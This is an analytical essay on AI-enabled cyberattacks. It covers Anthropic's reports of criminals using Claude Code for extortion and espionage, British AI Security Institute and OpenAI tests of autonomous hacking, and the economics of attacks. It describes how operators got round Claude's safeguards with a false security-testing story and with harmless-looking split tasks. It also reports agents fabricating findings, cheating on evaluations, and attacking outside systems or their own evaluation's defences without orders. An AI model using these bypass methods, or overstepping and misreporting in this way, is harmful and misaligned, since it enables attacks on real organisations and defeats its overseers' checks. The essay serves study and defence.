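Unlike penetration testers, who have to respect a client's limits, the criminal described in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) had no client and left much more to the agent. Over about a month, this person used Claude Code, an Anthropic agent for writing software, against at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. According to the report, the attacker copied sensitive records, threatened to publish them, and demanded between $75,000 and, in a few cases, more than $500,000.

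The attacker wrote a file of standing instructions that Claude Code read in every session. It contained a false story about authorised security testing, a list of preferred methods and rules for ranking targets. Within those instructions, Claude chose how to get into networks, which data to copy and how to word the threats. It also read the stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay. In a simulated session summary that Anthropic published to illustrate the case, the attacker has turned off the agent's requests for confirmation and told it to move on to the next victim after finishing with each one.

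In OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described Claude as "executing the operation end-to-end". Three months later, Anthropic said that humans were still very much directing the work in this case. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Claude carried out steps at every stage while a person kept telling it what to do. But Claude also set ransoms, a decision one might expect a criminal to make.

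### The espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a larger operation by a group it calls GTG-1002. The company investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and the authorities. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, identifies GTG-1002 as a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations: large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions and did not name the victims.

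The operators had built a framework, a program that split each attack into small jobs, gave them to copies of Claude, tracked the results and used them to set the next jobs. Claude worked mostly with ordinary open-source security tools. Splitting up the attack helped the operators get round Claude's safeguards, because each job looked harmless by itself. They also posed as employees of a security firm that was testing its clients' defences.

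Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases:

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Setting up | Very little | Chose the targets, built the framework and got Claude to cooperate |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' networks at once and looked for weak points | Read Claude's summary before the next phase |
| 3. Finding a way in | Found a flaw, wrote and tested code to exploit it, and used the code once a person agreed | Approved the exploitation |
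| 4. Moving through the network | Collected passwords and certificates and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed them and authorised access to the most sensitive systems |
| 5. Collecting data | Searched databases, copied records and sorted them by their value as intelligence | Approved the final choice of data to take |
| 6. Documentation | Kept a running record of the whole attack | Apparently handed continuing access to other teams |

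In a shorter public summary with the same title, Anthropic estimated that people had to make perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. In the penetration-testing trial by Yu and colleagues, assisted testers intervened about 57 times each on average in eight hours. The real gap is probably smaller, because Anthropic counted only critical decisions while Yu and colleagues counted every intervention, but this probably doesn't explain all of the tenfold difference.

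Some approvals also came late. In Anthropic's example of phase 3, the operator approved the exploitation after Claude had tested its code against the target. In the phase 5 example, Claude had created a hidden account for later use and downloaded the results before the operator reviewed anything.

### How much of the work Claude did

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It based this on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, but published no formula. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. The public summary first said thousands per second, which Anthropic corrected a day later. No person can work that fast, so software must have been running the attack at those moments. The speed is weaker evidence of how much of the judgement was Claude's, because the framework was also software. Anthropic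 also found that far more data went into the model than text came out, which fits a model sorting stolen files better than one explaining things to a person.

The full report gives times for two examples, which allow a rough check. In the first, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and looking around inside the network, while the operator spent two to ten minutes. Claude's share of the total time is about 97% if the short times go together (60 minutes against 2) and 96% if the long times do (240 minutes against 10).

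In the second example, Claude took two to six hours to extract a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes on review. Pairing the two shorter times and the two longer times, the same calculation gives ratios of 24 to 1 and 18 to 1, and shares of 96% and 95% for Claude. But a short run may have needed a long review. If the operator took ten minutes to review one hour of Claude's work in the first example, the ratio drops to 6 to 1 and Claude's share to 86%. Two hours of extraction with a 20-minute review give the same result.

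So Claude's share of the time in these examples is mostly above Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90%. The two may still be consistent, because the examples leave out choosing targets, setting up and some of the reviews. At the longest times, the two examples add up to ten hours for Claude and half an hour for the operator. If people did 10 to 20% of the work on such a target, they would have spent between 67 minutes and two and a half hours on it. That leaves between 37 minutes and two hours for everything else, which is plausible. Anthropic may also have been measuring something other than time.

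The time spent building the framework is a larger problem. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein says that building it was the hardest part of the system and took intensive human work. Suppose that it took 500 hours of human work, a number invented for this example, and that the operators then used the framework on 30 targets, with ten hours of agent time and half an hour of human time for each. Claude's share of the hours is 95% without the building time and 37% with it. With 300 targets, the share including the building time rises to 82%. Anthropic's full report applies its figure to "tactical work", which seems to exclude building the framework. The public summary makes a bigger claim by applying the figure to the campaign, and the published times can't support that claim if building the framework was part of the campaign.

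### Time and decisions

Even an exact share of the time would be weak evidence of who was in charge. Someone who spends a minute starting a network scan that runs for eight hours accounts for only 0.2% of the time, but nobody would call the scanner the attacker. Claude did much more than a scanner, since it chose its next steps based on what it found. But people had decided to spy, picked the organisations to target and could still stop the operation.

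The percentage of choices made by people during an intrusion can understate their influence, because it treats every choice as equally important. For example, if Claude made 2,000 small choices and people made five, the human share would be about a quarter of one per cent. But if the operator had refused at the first approval point, almost none of the other choices would have come up.

*Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026), a paper on what such attacks mean for Africa, concludes from the campaign that the language model has become "the attacker, supervised". The model did carry out most of the steps, but its supervisors made the decisions on which everything else depended. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, is more careful. It says that people have moved from operating to supervising,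 and that Claude Code could not have run the operation without the framework they built.

However, human supervision can be minimal. An operator who spends two minutes on an hour of work mostly sees what Claude included in its report. If the operators approved everything they saw, their approval points only slowed the attack slightly. A record of how often they refused or told Claude to do something differently would help show how much control they had, but Anthropic has not published one.

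### Results that people had to check

Claude also made things up. It often overstated its findings, and it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic says the operators therefore had to check every result carefully, which it considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Reviews of two to ten minutes leave little time for careful validation. Perhaps the operators checked less than they should have, or did much of the checking outside the steps that Anthropic timed. Some errors also take little time to catch. Software can test whether a password works, but distinguishing a trade secret from published information requires someone who knows the company's business fairly well. The operators' remaining work probably included much of this second kind of checking, which takes expertise as well as time.

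### The critics

Security researchers objected within days, mainly to what Anthropic had left out. Reports on intrusions normally include indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files, so that other organisations can search their own systems for them. Toby Murray, a security researcher at the University of Melbourne (not the Murray of the risk model in the first section), objected in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that Anthropic had not included these indicators. He also found the development unsurprising and pointed to the model's unreliability and the attackers' low success rate. A specialist who writes as djnn complained that hardly anything in the report could be verified, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

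Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the missing indicators suggested Anthropic did not want to be called out, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). BleepingComputer had asked the company for technical information and got no answer. In reply, Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with it. That would have helped those organisations, but everyone else still had to take Anthropic's word for what happened.

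Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for going public but wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had stepped in and how reliable the results were. Her questions bear directly on the 80 to 90% figure. Klein's answer about sharing indicators does not address them, because an indicator such as an internet address can help a company find an intruder but doesn't show whether a person or a model chose the intruder's next step.

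The attribution to China had a similar problem. Anthropic expressed high confidence in it, but The Record noted that the company had not explained why, and SC Media added that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed the link. Klein later told CyberScoop that the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and that the targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would probably want. He said the operators also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday, but that he could not disclose everything. Working hours are weak evidence because an impostor can copy them, but the overlaps would be stronger evidence if outsiders could examine them.

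MITRE has since added the campaign to its ATT&CK catalogue and calls the group a "likely China nexus" actor. It took the techniques in its entry from Anthropic's report, so the entry is not independent confirmation.

Other critics doubted that the campaign was very new. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Beaumont said the attackers "aren't inventing something new". Many researchers compared Claude to Metasploit, a toolkit that has helped people run known exploits for decades without making hackers much more dangerous. Dan Tentler, who founded the security company Phobos Group, did not believe that attackers could get so much out of models that gave everyone else flattery, refusals and nonsense. Anthropic's account of the role-play and the split-up tasks partly explains how the attackers avoided refusals, but its only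 explanation of how the framework handled the nonsense is that people checked for it.

Anthropic agreed that the tools were ordinary and said the novelty was in how the attackers had coordinated them. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Tim Mitchell, a researcher at the security company Sophos, explained that both sides could be right because the attacker used existing tools but had an agent operate them in place of a person. Defenders therefore face no new tools, but have much less time to notice an attack. Beaumont's point is useful for deciding what to install on a company's network, but it does little to rebut the claim that a person no longer has to operate the tools. The comparison with Metasploit fails for the same reason, since somebody has to decide what to do with Metasploit.

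The low success rate is a better objection. SC Media took a "handful" of 30 to mean roughly 10 to 17%, and Ars Technica asked whether the group would have done better with more traditional methods. Nobody knows, because there was no comparison group of similar spies attacking similar targets by hand. But a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer victims. Suppose a team working by hand could have attacked only five of these organisations and got into two. Its success rate would have been 40%, but an automated campaign that got into four of 30 would have had twice as many victims. Klein thought the work would have taken a team of about ten people.

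Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that regulators would eliminate open-source models. Anthropic has an interest in the story because it sells models to defenders and to people who worry about attackers. Meta had an opposing interest because it had released models for anyone to download, but neither company's interest shows whether the report is accurate.

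### Evidence from 2026

Much of what Anthropic learned over the following year fits its description of the intrusions. *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (Davison, 2026) summarises its study of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share of attackers Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques is no longer a good guide to an attacker's own ability.

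These were cases with enough detail to analyse, and Anthropic scored them itself, so the percentages may not hold for attackers in general. Most of these attackers were not running anything like GTG-1002's campaign. About two thirds used AI to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware, while only 54 of the 832 used it to move through a network they had already entered.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the methods of GTG-1002 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. According to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), anyone can now download frameworks that reproduce much of what the group had to build. In one extortion case, agents did nearly all the work of stealing more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate tenants in about 34 hours. People still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

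This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reported that security experts largely applauded, although the company gave no broad figures on how much misuse it detects. Microsoft had already described a hotel Wi-Fi operation by one of the groups, which was Russian, and Anthropic cited that investigation. Microsoft's investigation supports the claim that the operation took place, but not necessarily Anthropic's account of how much of it Claude did.

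It is now clear that agents can link the stages of an attack. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated defence, compares GTG-1002's campaign, which involved four to six human decisions, with a breach in July 2026 that agents carried out from start to finish. The later cases don't show whether Claude did 80 to 90% of the work in September 2025. The indicators Anthropic published in 2026 concern later operations, and Easterly's questions about the September campaign are mostly unanswered.

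### Skill, attention, intent and exposure

The GTG-1002 campaign weakened the assumption that the attacker supplies the skill. Claude found flaws, wrote the code to exploit them and worked out which systems stolen passwords opened, tasks that trained people had previously done. The operators still needed expertise to build the framework and recognise false results, and they were probably already professionals. The campaign is therefore good evidence that experts can hand over much of their work to Claude, but weak evidence that novices can do the same. The evidence about novices comes more from later developments, particularly frameworks that anyone can download.

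It also weakened the assumption about attention. If each target took between 67 minutes and two and a half hours of human work, as calculated above, an operator working from nine to six could handle three to eight targets a day while Claude worked on several at once. The operator's time still limits the number of attacks, but much less than if a person had to carry out each step.

The intent still came from people, who wanted the information, chose whom to steal it from, and had to lie to Claude about what it was doing. This was misuse under any of the older definitions.

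The operators could also still be caught, in principle. Anthropic could ban their accounts and trace their habits. Spies who work for their own government have little to fear from foreign police, but that was already true when they carried out intrusions by hand. Using an American company's model may even have made them easier to find. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group trying to stay hidden would probably have built something in-house, and that she suspected this one wanted the US government to notice.

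## 2024 to 2026: tests of how far agents get without help

Outsiders could not check how much of the September 2025 campaign Claude had carried out, because Anthropic published only part of what it knew. In a controlled test, the testers decide beforehand how much help an agent gets and can record everything it does. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested how well AI models can carry out computer attacks since 2023. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports AISI's strongest result so far, in which both of these OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never broke in. Nobody helped the agents during the attack, and AISI had not planted a route for them to find.

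The models' cyber safeguards were off, so an ordinary user would not get the same results. Still, the results are good evidence that an agent can get through a fairly well-secured network by itself. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

### How testers measure autonomy

The simplest test is a hacking puzzle called a capture-the-flag challenge. The tester hides a string of characters (the flag) in a system with a weakness, and the agent passes if it retrieves the flag. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four levels of difficulty, from puzzles for people with a technical background but little security knowledge to puzzles for specialists with at least ten years' experience.

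Puzzles are easy to score, but each one tests a single skill. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) criticizes puzzles as unrealistic, not complex enough and poor at representing the monitoring that real defenders use. Models may also have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which consists of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. This would work for a real attacker too, but it makes the score a bad guide to how Astra handles flaws it has never seen. OpenAI therefore ran a second version with flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two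 previously unknown flaws.

In July 2026 AISI reported that agents had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to read what an agent did as well as check whether it found the flag.

A cyber range is a simulated network in which the agent has to complete a chain of many steps. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 computers. According to The Decoder, the agent starts without any login details and has to find weaknesses, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The attacker already has access to the network at the start, so the range leaves out the work of getting in. AISI also deliberately built a route through the network, whereas a real attacker can't be sure that one exists.

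Task length is a way to put many separate tasks on one scale. Testers time human experts on each task, or estimate the time, and then work out how the agent's success rate falls as the human time rises. The length at which the agent succeeds half the time is its 50% time horizon. A simple curve for this is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time an expert needs, h is the 50% horizon and b describes how steeply success falls. Suppose h is four hours and b is 1. The agent then completes half of the four-hour tasks and 80% of the one-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is only one hour. AISI mostly reports the 80% figure. It calculates horizons from its puzzles rather than its ranges, so they have the same gaps as the puzzles do.

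### What agents could not do in 2024 and 2025

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, gave GPT-4 a web browser and some documents about hacking, and had it attack 15 practice websites, each with one kind of flaw. It broke into 11 of them in at least one of five attempts, but failed on several of the harder flaws. It found a flaw in only one of about 50 real websites. Each target was a single website, so the agent never had to move from one machine to another.

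In *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks* (2025), Singer and colleagues tested whether language models could carry out such attacks on ten simulated networks. Popular models nearly always failed, often because they chose irrelevant commands or got the details wrong. The team then built Incalmo, software that turns a model's general orders, such as to scan a network or infect a machine, into working commands. With this help, models achieved at least part of the goal in nine of the ten networks. They could plan an attack reasonably well but needed human-written software to carry it out, much as GTG-1002's operators needed their framework.

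In August 2025 the security company ESET found what it believed was the first ransomware run by AI. It was a New York University prototype, described in *Ransomware 3.0*. The program contained written instructions instead of finished attack code. Once on a machine, it had a language model write new code to search the files, steal or encrypt them, and compose a ransom note for that victim. But the researchers assumed the program was already on the victim's machine, so the prototype did not show that a model could break in.

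### The Last Ones and what followed

The Last Ones required an agent to find its own way through a network and write its own commands. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it finished in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles, and no model could solve any of these before April 2025.

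Mythos Preview did not finish AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office computers and never properly tried the industrial equipment, so the result does not show that models are bad at attacking it.

A newer version of Mythos Preview soon passed that limit, finishing The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with the former U.S. AI Safety Institute, found that the best American models reached step 28.5 on average. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, averaged step 17 but finished once in ten attempts.

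One success is enough to show that an attack is possible, but ten attempts are too few to measure a model's success rate precisely. If a model succeeds three times in ten, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the gap between three and six successes may be partly luck. The average number of steps is a steadier guide to which model is better.

The budget for each attempt also matters. Testers measure it in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. Until recently, a larger budget rarely helped. AISI explains that many older models lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from failures and could not plan far ahead, so they used most of the extra tokens without making progress. Newer models get further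 with a larger budget.

Newer agents change what a person has to contribute to an attack. Clymer and colleagues had modelled attackers who give up when safeguards add too many days of work. These agents keep working for as long as someone pays for their tokens, and they don't need a person to stay interested.

Cyber ability has also spread to open-weight models, which anyone can download. AISI estimated in July 2026 that these models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi model did about as well as Mythos 5, released in June, on three newer ranges with stronger security, though neither finished the hardest range. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.1, which it says matches or beats Mythos 5 across its internal cyber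 tests. The open model matters more when considering who can be stopped, because Moonshot cannot ban the account of someone who runs Kimi on their own computers.

### Extrapolating from task length

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and it was unclear whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

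Such figures invite people to calculate when agents will reach some level. If the horizon is h₀ today and doubles every d months, the time until it reaches H is

T = d × log₂(H / h₀)

AISI puts the 80% horizon of the best models at roughly two hours, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. If H is a 40-hour working week, the horizon has to double about 4.3 times to reach it. Counting from April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared, that would happen in December 2027 with a doubling time of 4.7 months, or in early 2029 with a doubling time of eight months.

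But the two-hour figure depends on the token budget. With 50 million tokens per task, AISI's estimate for the best models rises to about 14 hours. A 40-hour week is only 1.5 doublings beyond that, so the 4.7-month trend would reach it in November 2026, more than a year before the December 2027 date. The trend is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which would make the date earlier still. The choice of models has a smaller effect. Omitting any single model from AISI's February estimate gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which changes the December 2027 date by less than three months.

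The calculation also makes two unsafe assumptions, that progress stays exponential and that 40-hour tasks resemble shorter ones. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more, so nobody has measured a 40-hour horizon. AISI timed human experts on a little over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest, so errors in the estimates for long tasks would make the horizons wrong too.

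Extrapolation is still useful for deciding how soon to prepare, since all of these versions give dates within about three years of April 2026. But none of them is a reliable forecast of when agents will be able to carry out a real attack that takes a person a week, because the tasks are self-contained and none includes a security team trying to stop the agent.

### Hardened targets and live defenders

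Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, write that Mythos Preview struggled in AISI's tests to get into a hardened, actively defended environment. AISI's April report describes no such test. AISI wrote that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools and did not penalise actions that would have set off alarms, so it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

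Later tests used harder targets. OpenAI had Astra look for unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the core of an operating system. OpenAI's experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but they could not suggest ideas or choose where Astra looked. Astra could run up to 64 subagents (helper copies that work on parts of the problem). After 29 hours, it had broken out of the browser and could run code on the computer. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained higher privileges on the operating system within 12 hours.

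The attack needed no human ideas, but a person caught the mistake about the browser. An attacker working alone would have found the mistake when the attack failed on a real target, and could then have asked for the same correction.

The security company Irregular got less alarming results on some of its targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. But OpenAI also describes the browser and operating system in its own test as hardened. The results most likely differ because the two companies tested different products in different configurations. "Hardened" has no fixed meaning here, so it is a poor basis for a safety threshold.

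Hardening a system leaves fewer weaknesses to exploit, while defending it also involves people and software that notice an intruder and respond. That response can change an attacker's chance of eventually getting in. Suppose an agent breaks into a network in 30% of attempts, as Mythos Preview did in April. Over ten attempts, its chance of getting in at least once is 97% if the attempts are independent and failures have no consequences, but it stays at 30% if the first failure alerts defenders who then lock the agent out for good.

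Long attacks are especially vulnerable to detection. If each of 32 steps has a 5% chance of being noticed and stopped, even an agent that makes no technical mistakes will finish only about 19% of the time. The 5% figure is hypothetical, but the example shows why results from an undefended range can't simply be applied to a bank.

Agents may not be improving much at staying hidden. In Irregular's tests, Astra's average success rate in long attack scenarios was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that required evasion, Astra averaged 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 51%. This evidence is thin, because the set that included the evasion tasks had only 22 challenges, but little other evidence on the question has been published.

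AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a test of agents on a copy of AISI's own research platform, with the same monitoring as the real one. Each agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and had to reach data that a researcher shouldn't be able to read. One model linked five steps to get into other users' work. A basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the agents' activity, so an organisation with only that system would have received no alerts, despite the agents' lack of stealth. A more advanced system flagged some of the activity, including repeated attempts to take over login credentials.

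### The tester supplies the intent

In all of these attack tests, a person told the agent to attack. AISI notes that Mythos Preview was "explicitly directed" to do so and had been given network access. Nobody then told the agent which flaw to use, so a pass is evidence that it has the skill. Nobody read its results and decided what to try next either, so a pass on a long range is also evidence that it can work without a person's attention. But because the tester supplied the intent, an agent that would never attack unprompted could get the same score as one that would attack at every opportunity.

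The chance that an agent carries out an attack nobody ordered is

q × p

where q is the chance that it starts one and p is the chance that it succeeds once it has started. Puzzles and ranges measure p. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that agents carry out ten million tasks a day and start an unordered attack in one task out of every 100,000. That is 100 attempts a day, all harmless if p is zero and all break-ins if p is 100%. If q is zero, a perfect score on Zero Energy adds nothing to this particular risk. It still adds a great deal to the risk from people who would give the order.

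Measuring q requires a different kind of test, in which the agent has an opportunity to go beyond its task. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's hacking evaluations attacked an outside company. OpenAI then built a test from the hardest tasks in that evaluation, in which the agent could either work on the task or try to break into the security systems around it. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

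That looks like a large improvement, but in September AISI reported that, in its own simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or a supplier that the target trusts. Both results can be true, because the agents faced different incentives in the two tests. Still, someone who had seen only OpenAI's test would probably have expected the opposite of AISI's result, so a low q in one setting is weak evidence about q in another. Astra's advantage in skill over GPT-5.6 Sol was more consistent, appearing on tests by OpenAI, Irregular and AISI.

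## What changes when agents replace skilled attackers

A high score on a cyber range means that an agent can carry out an attack. How many attacks people will launch with it depends largely on the cost of each one, which until recently was mostly the cost of skilled people's time. Such people were scarce and expensive, they got tired, and some had scruples. The human bottleneck is the limit these constraints put on the number of attacks.

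### Why attackers leave most people alone

Many internet users reuse passwords or ignore updates, yet most come to no harm in a given year. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that the usual view, in which a user is only as safe as their weakest point, leaves out the attacker's costs. Someone who attacks millions of people at once pays for every attempt, including the failures, so the attack has to make a profit on average. For example, knowing the name of a user's dog may open an occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the names are worth.

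According to notes on their 2011 talk at the blog rud.is, their rule is that an attacker attacks when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. For a single attempt, with the costs written out, the condition is

p × V > labour + computing

where p is the chance of success, as before, and V is what the attacker gets from a success. V can be much smaller than D, the damage to the victim. A gang may collect $5,000 from a firm that loses $200,000 in business.

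To put invented numbers on the dog example, suppose one name in 10,000 opens an account from which the attacker takes $1,000. Each name is then worth ten cents on average. Paying a person $12 an hour to spend ten minutes finding a name costs the attacker $2, but a language model that finds it for two cents makes the attack profitable. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, suggest that models could collect personal details this way to guess passwords and security answers, though they did not test it.

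The same reasoning applies to companies. In the table below, which also uses invented numbers, every attempt has a 2% chance of success. An attempt by hand costs $202, for five hours of a person's time at $40 an hour and $2 of computing. An attempt by an agent costs $24, for six minutes of a person's time at the same rate and $20 of computing.

| Attacker's takings from a success | Number of such firms | Average takings per attempt | Worth attacking by hand ($202)? | Worth attacking with an agent ($24)? |
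|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 1,000 | $400 | Yes | Yes |
| $4,000 | 10,000 | $80 | No | Yes |
| $500 | 100,000 | $10 | No | No |

If attackers try every worthwhile firm once, the number of victims rises from 20 to 220, while the attackers' takings only triple, from $400,000 to $1.2 million. Nearly all the new victims are firms that were previously not worth robbing. An agent with half a person's success rate would still bring in an average of $40 from each attempt on a firm in the middle row, at a cost of $24.

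### Which steps cost the most

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that the main danger from AI in this field is a sharp fall in the cost of steps that used to be slow or to need rare expertise. To find those steps, the team asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would take to repeat 13 notorious attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the SolarWinds breach. For each of the seven stages of the kill chain, the experts estimated the other expenses and the days of work an average Google specialist would need without AI. The team priced a year's work at $500,000 and called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.

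Weaponisation, which means preparing the malicious software, was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks and took about 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and took about 19%. Exploitation, which gets much of the attention in AI testing, averaged only about 10%. One company's staff estimated these figures for some of the most damaging attacks on record, so the shares may be quite different for an attack on a small business.

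On these figures, an attack would cost 64% of what it did before if AI made weaponisation free and changed nothing else, and about 45% if reconnaissance became free too. AI would have to take over nearly every stage to make attacks ten times cheaper, so an agent that does the whole job passably can lower the cost more than an excellent tool for one stage. When Rodriguez and colleagues tested a Gemini model in early 2025, it solved only 11 of 50 challenges, and they concluded that AI was mainly adding speed and scale. The agents that have since finished AISI's 32-step range come much closer to covering every stage of an attack.

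Carlini and colleagues considered attackers' income as well as their costs. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but nowhere near a thousand times less, so criminals mostly ignore the program with fewer users. They also treat all their victims alike, usually by encrypting files and demanding a ransom, because they don't have time to work out what each victim would pay most to protect.

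A model has time to search each victim's data for blackmail material. Researchers tested this on the public emails of 150 Enron employees. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet only to describe the people each employee wrote to, and it worked out that one man was having an affair with a colleague, which would be excellent material for blackmail. Running the model on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars. A few months later, the extortionist in Anthropic's August 2025 report had Claude read victims' financial records to set the ransoms, so at least one criminal already thought this kind of tailoring was worth paying for.

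The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet examine 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It reported flaws in 54 of them, of which 19 were real and three were serious. This cost $270, or $90 for each serious flaw. The team judged that this was not yet profitable, since companies with millions of users offered an average reward of only $501 for a flaw of this type.

The bill also leaves out the researchers' manual checking. If each of the 54 reports took half an hour to check at $60 an hour (again, invented figures), this would have cost $1,620, six times as much as the model. Most of the labour would then have moved from finding flaws to rejecting false reports. The team expected the cost of checking to fall almost to zero once models could test their own findings, as the agents in AISI's and OpenAI's later tests routinely did.

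### Agents and professionals by the hour

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) compared ten professionals with several agents on a real university network of about 8,000 machines. The professionals had up to ten hours each. The researchers also built their own agent, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to helper models. They ran two versions of it, one using only GPT-5 and the other using a mixture of models from three companies.

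The version of ARTEMIS that outperformed nine of the ten professionals cost $59 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18-an-hour version outperformed five. The paper's abstract mentions the first version's result and the second version's cost.

| | Price per hour | Place among 15 | Valid findings | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | $18 | 7th | 6 | $30 |
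| ARTEMIS with mixed models | $59 | 2nd | 9 | $66 |
| Average professional | $60 | – | 7 | $87 |

The last column is a rough calculation that spreads the costs evenly over ten hours and ignores how serious each finding was. It also leaves out the time needed to identify the GPT-5 version's five false reports. The $60 comes from the average American salary for the job, while the participants received a flat $2,000. The test was also easier for everyone because the university's IT staff knew about it and allowed actions they would normally have stopped.

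On these figures, an agent was cheaper than a professional at the end of 2025, but not by enough for price alone to transform crime. Supply may matter more, because a criminal can start a hundred agents in an afternoon but could take years to find a hundred competent and willing people.

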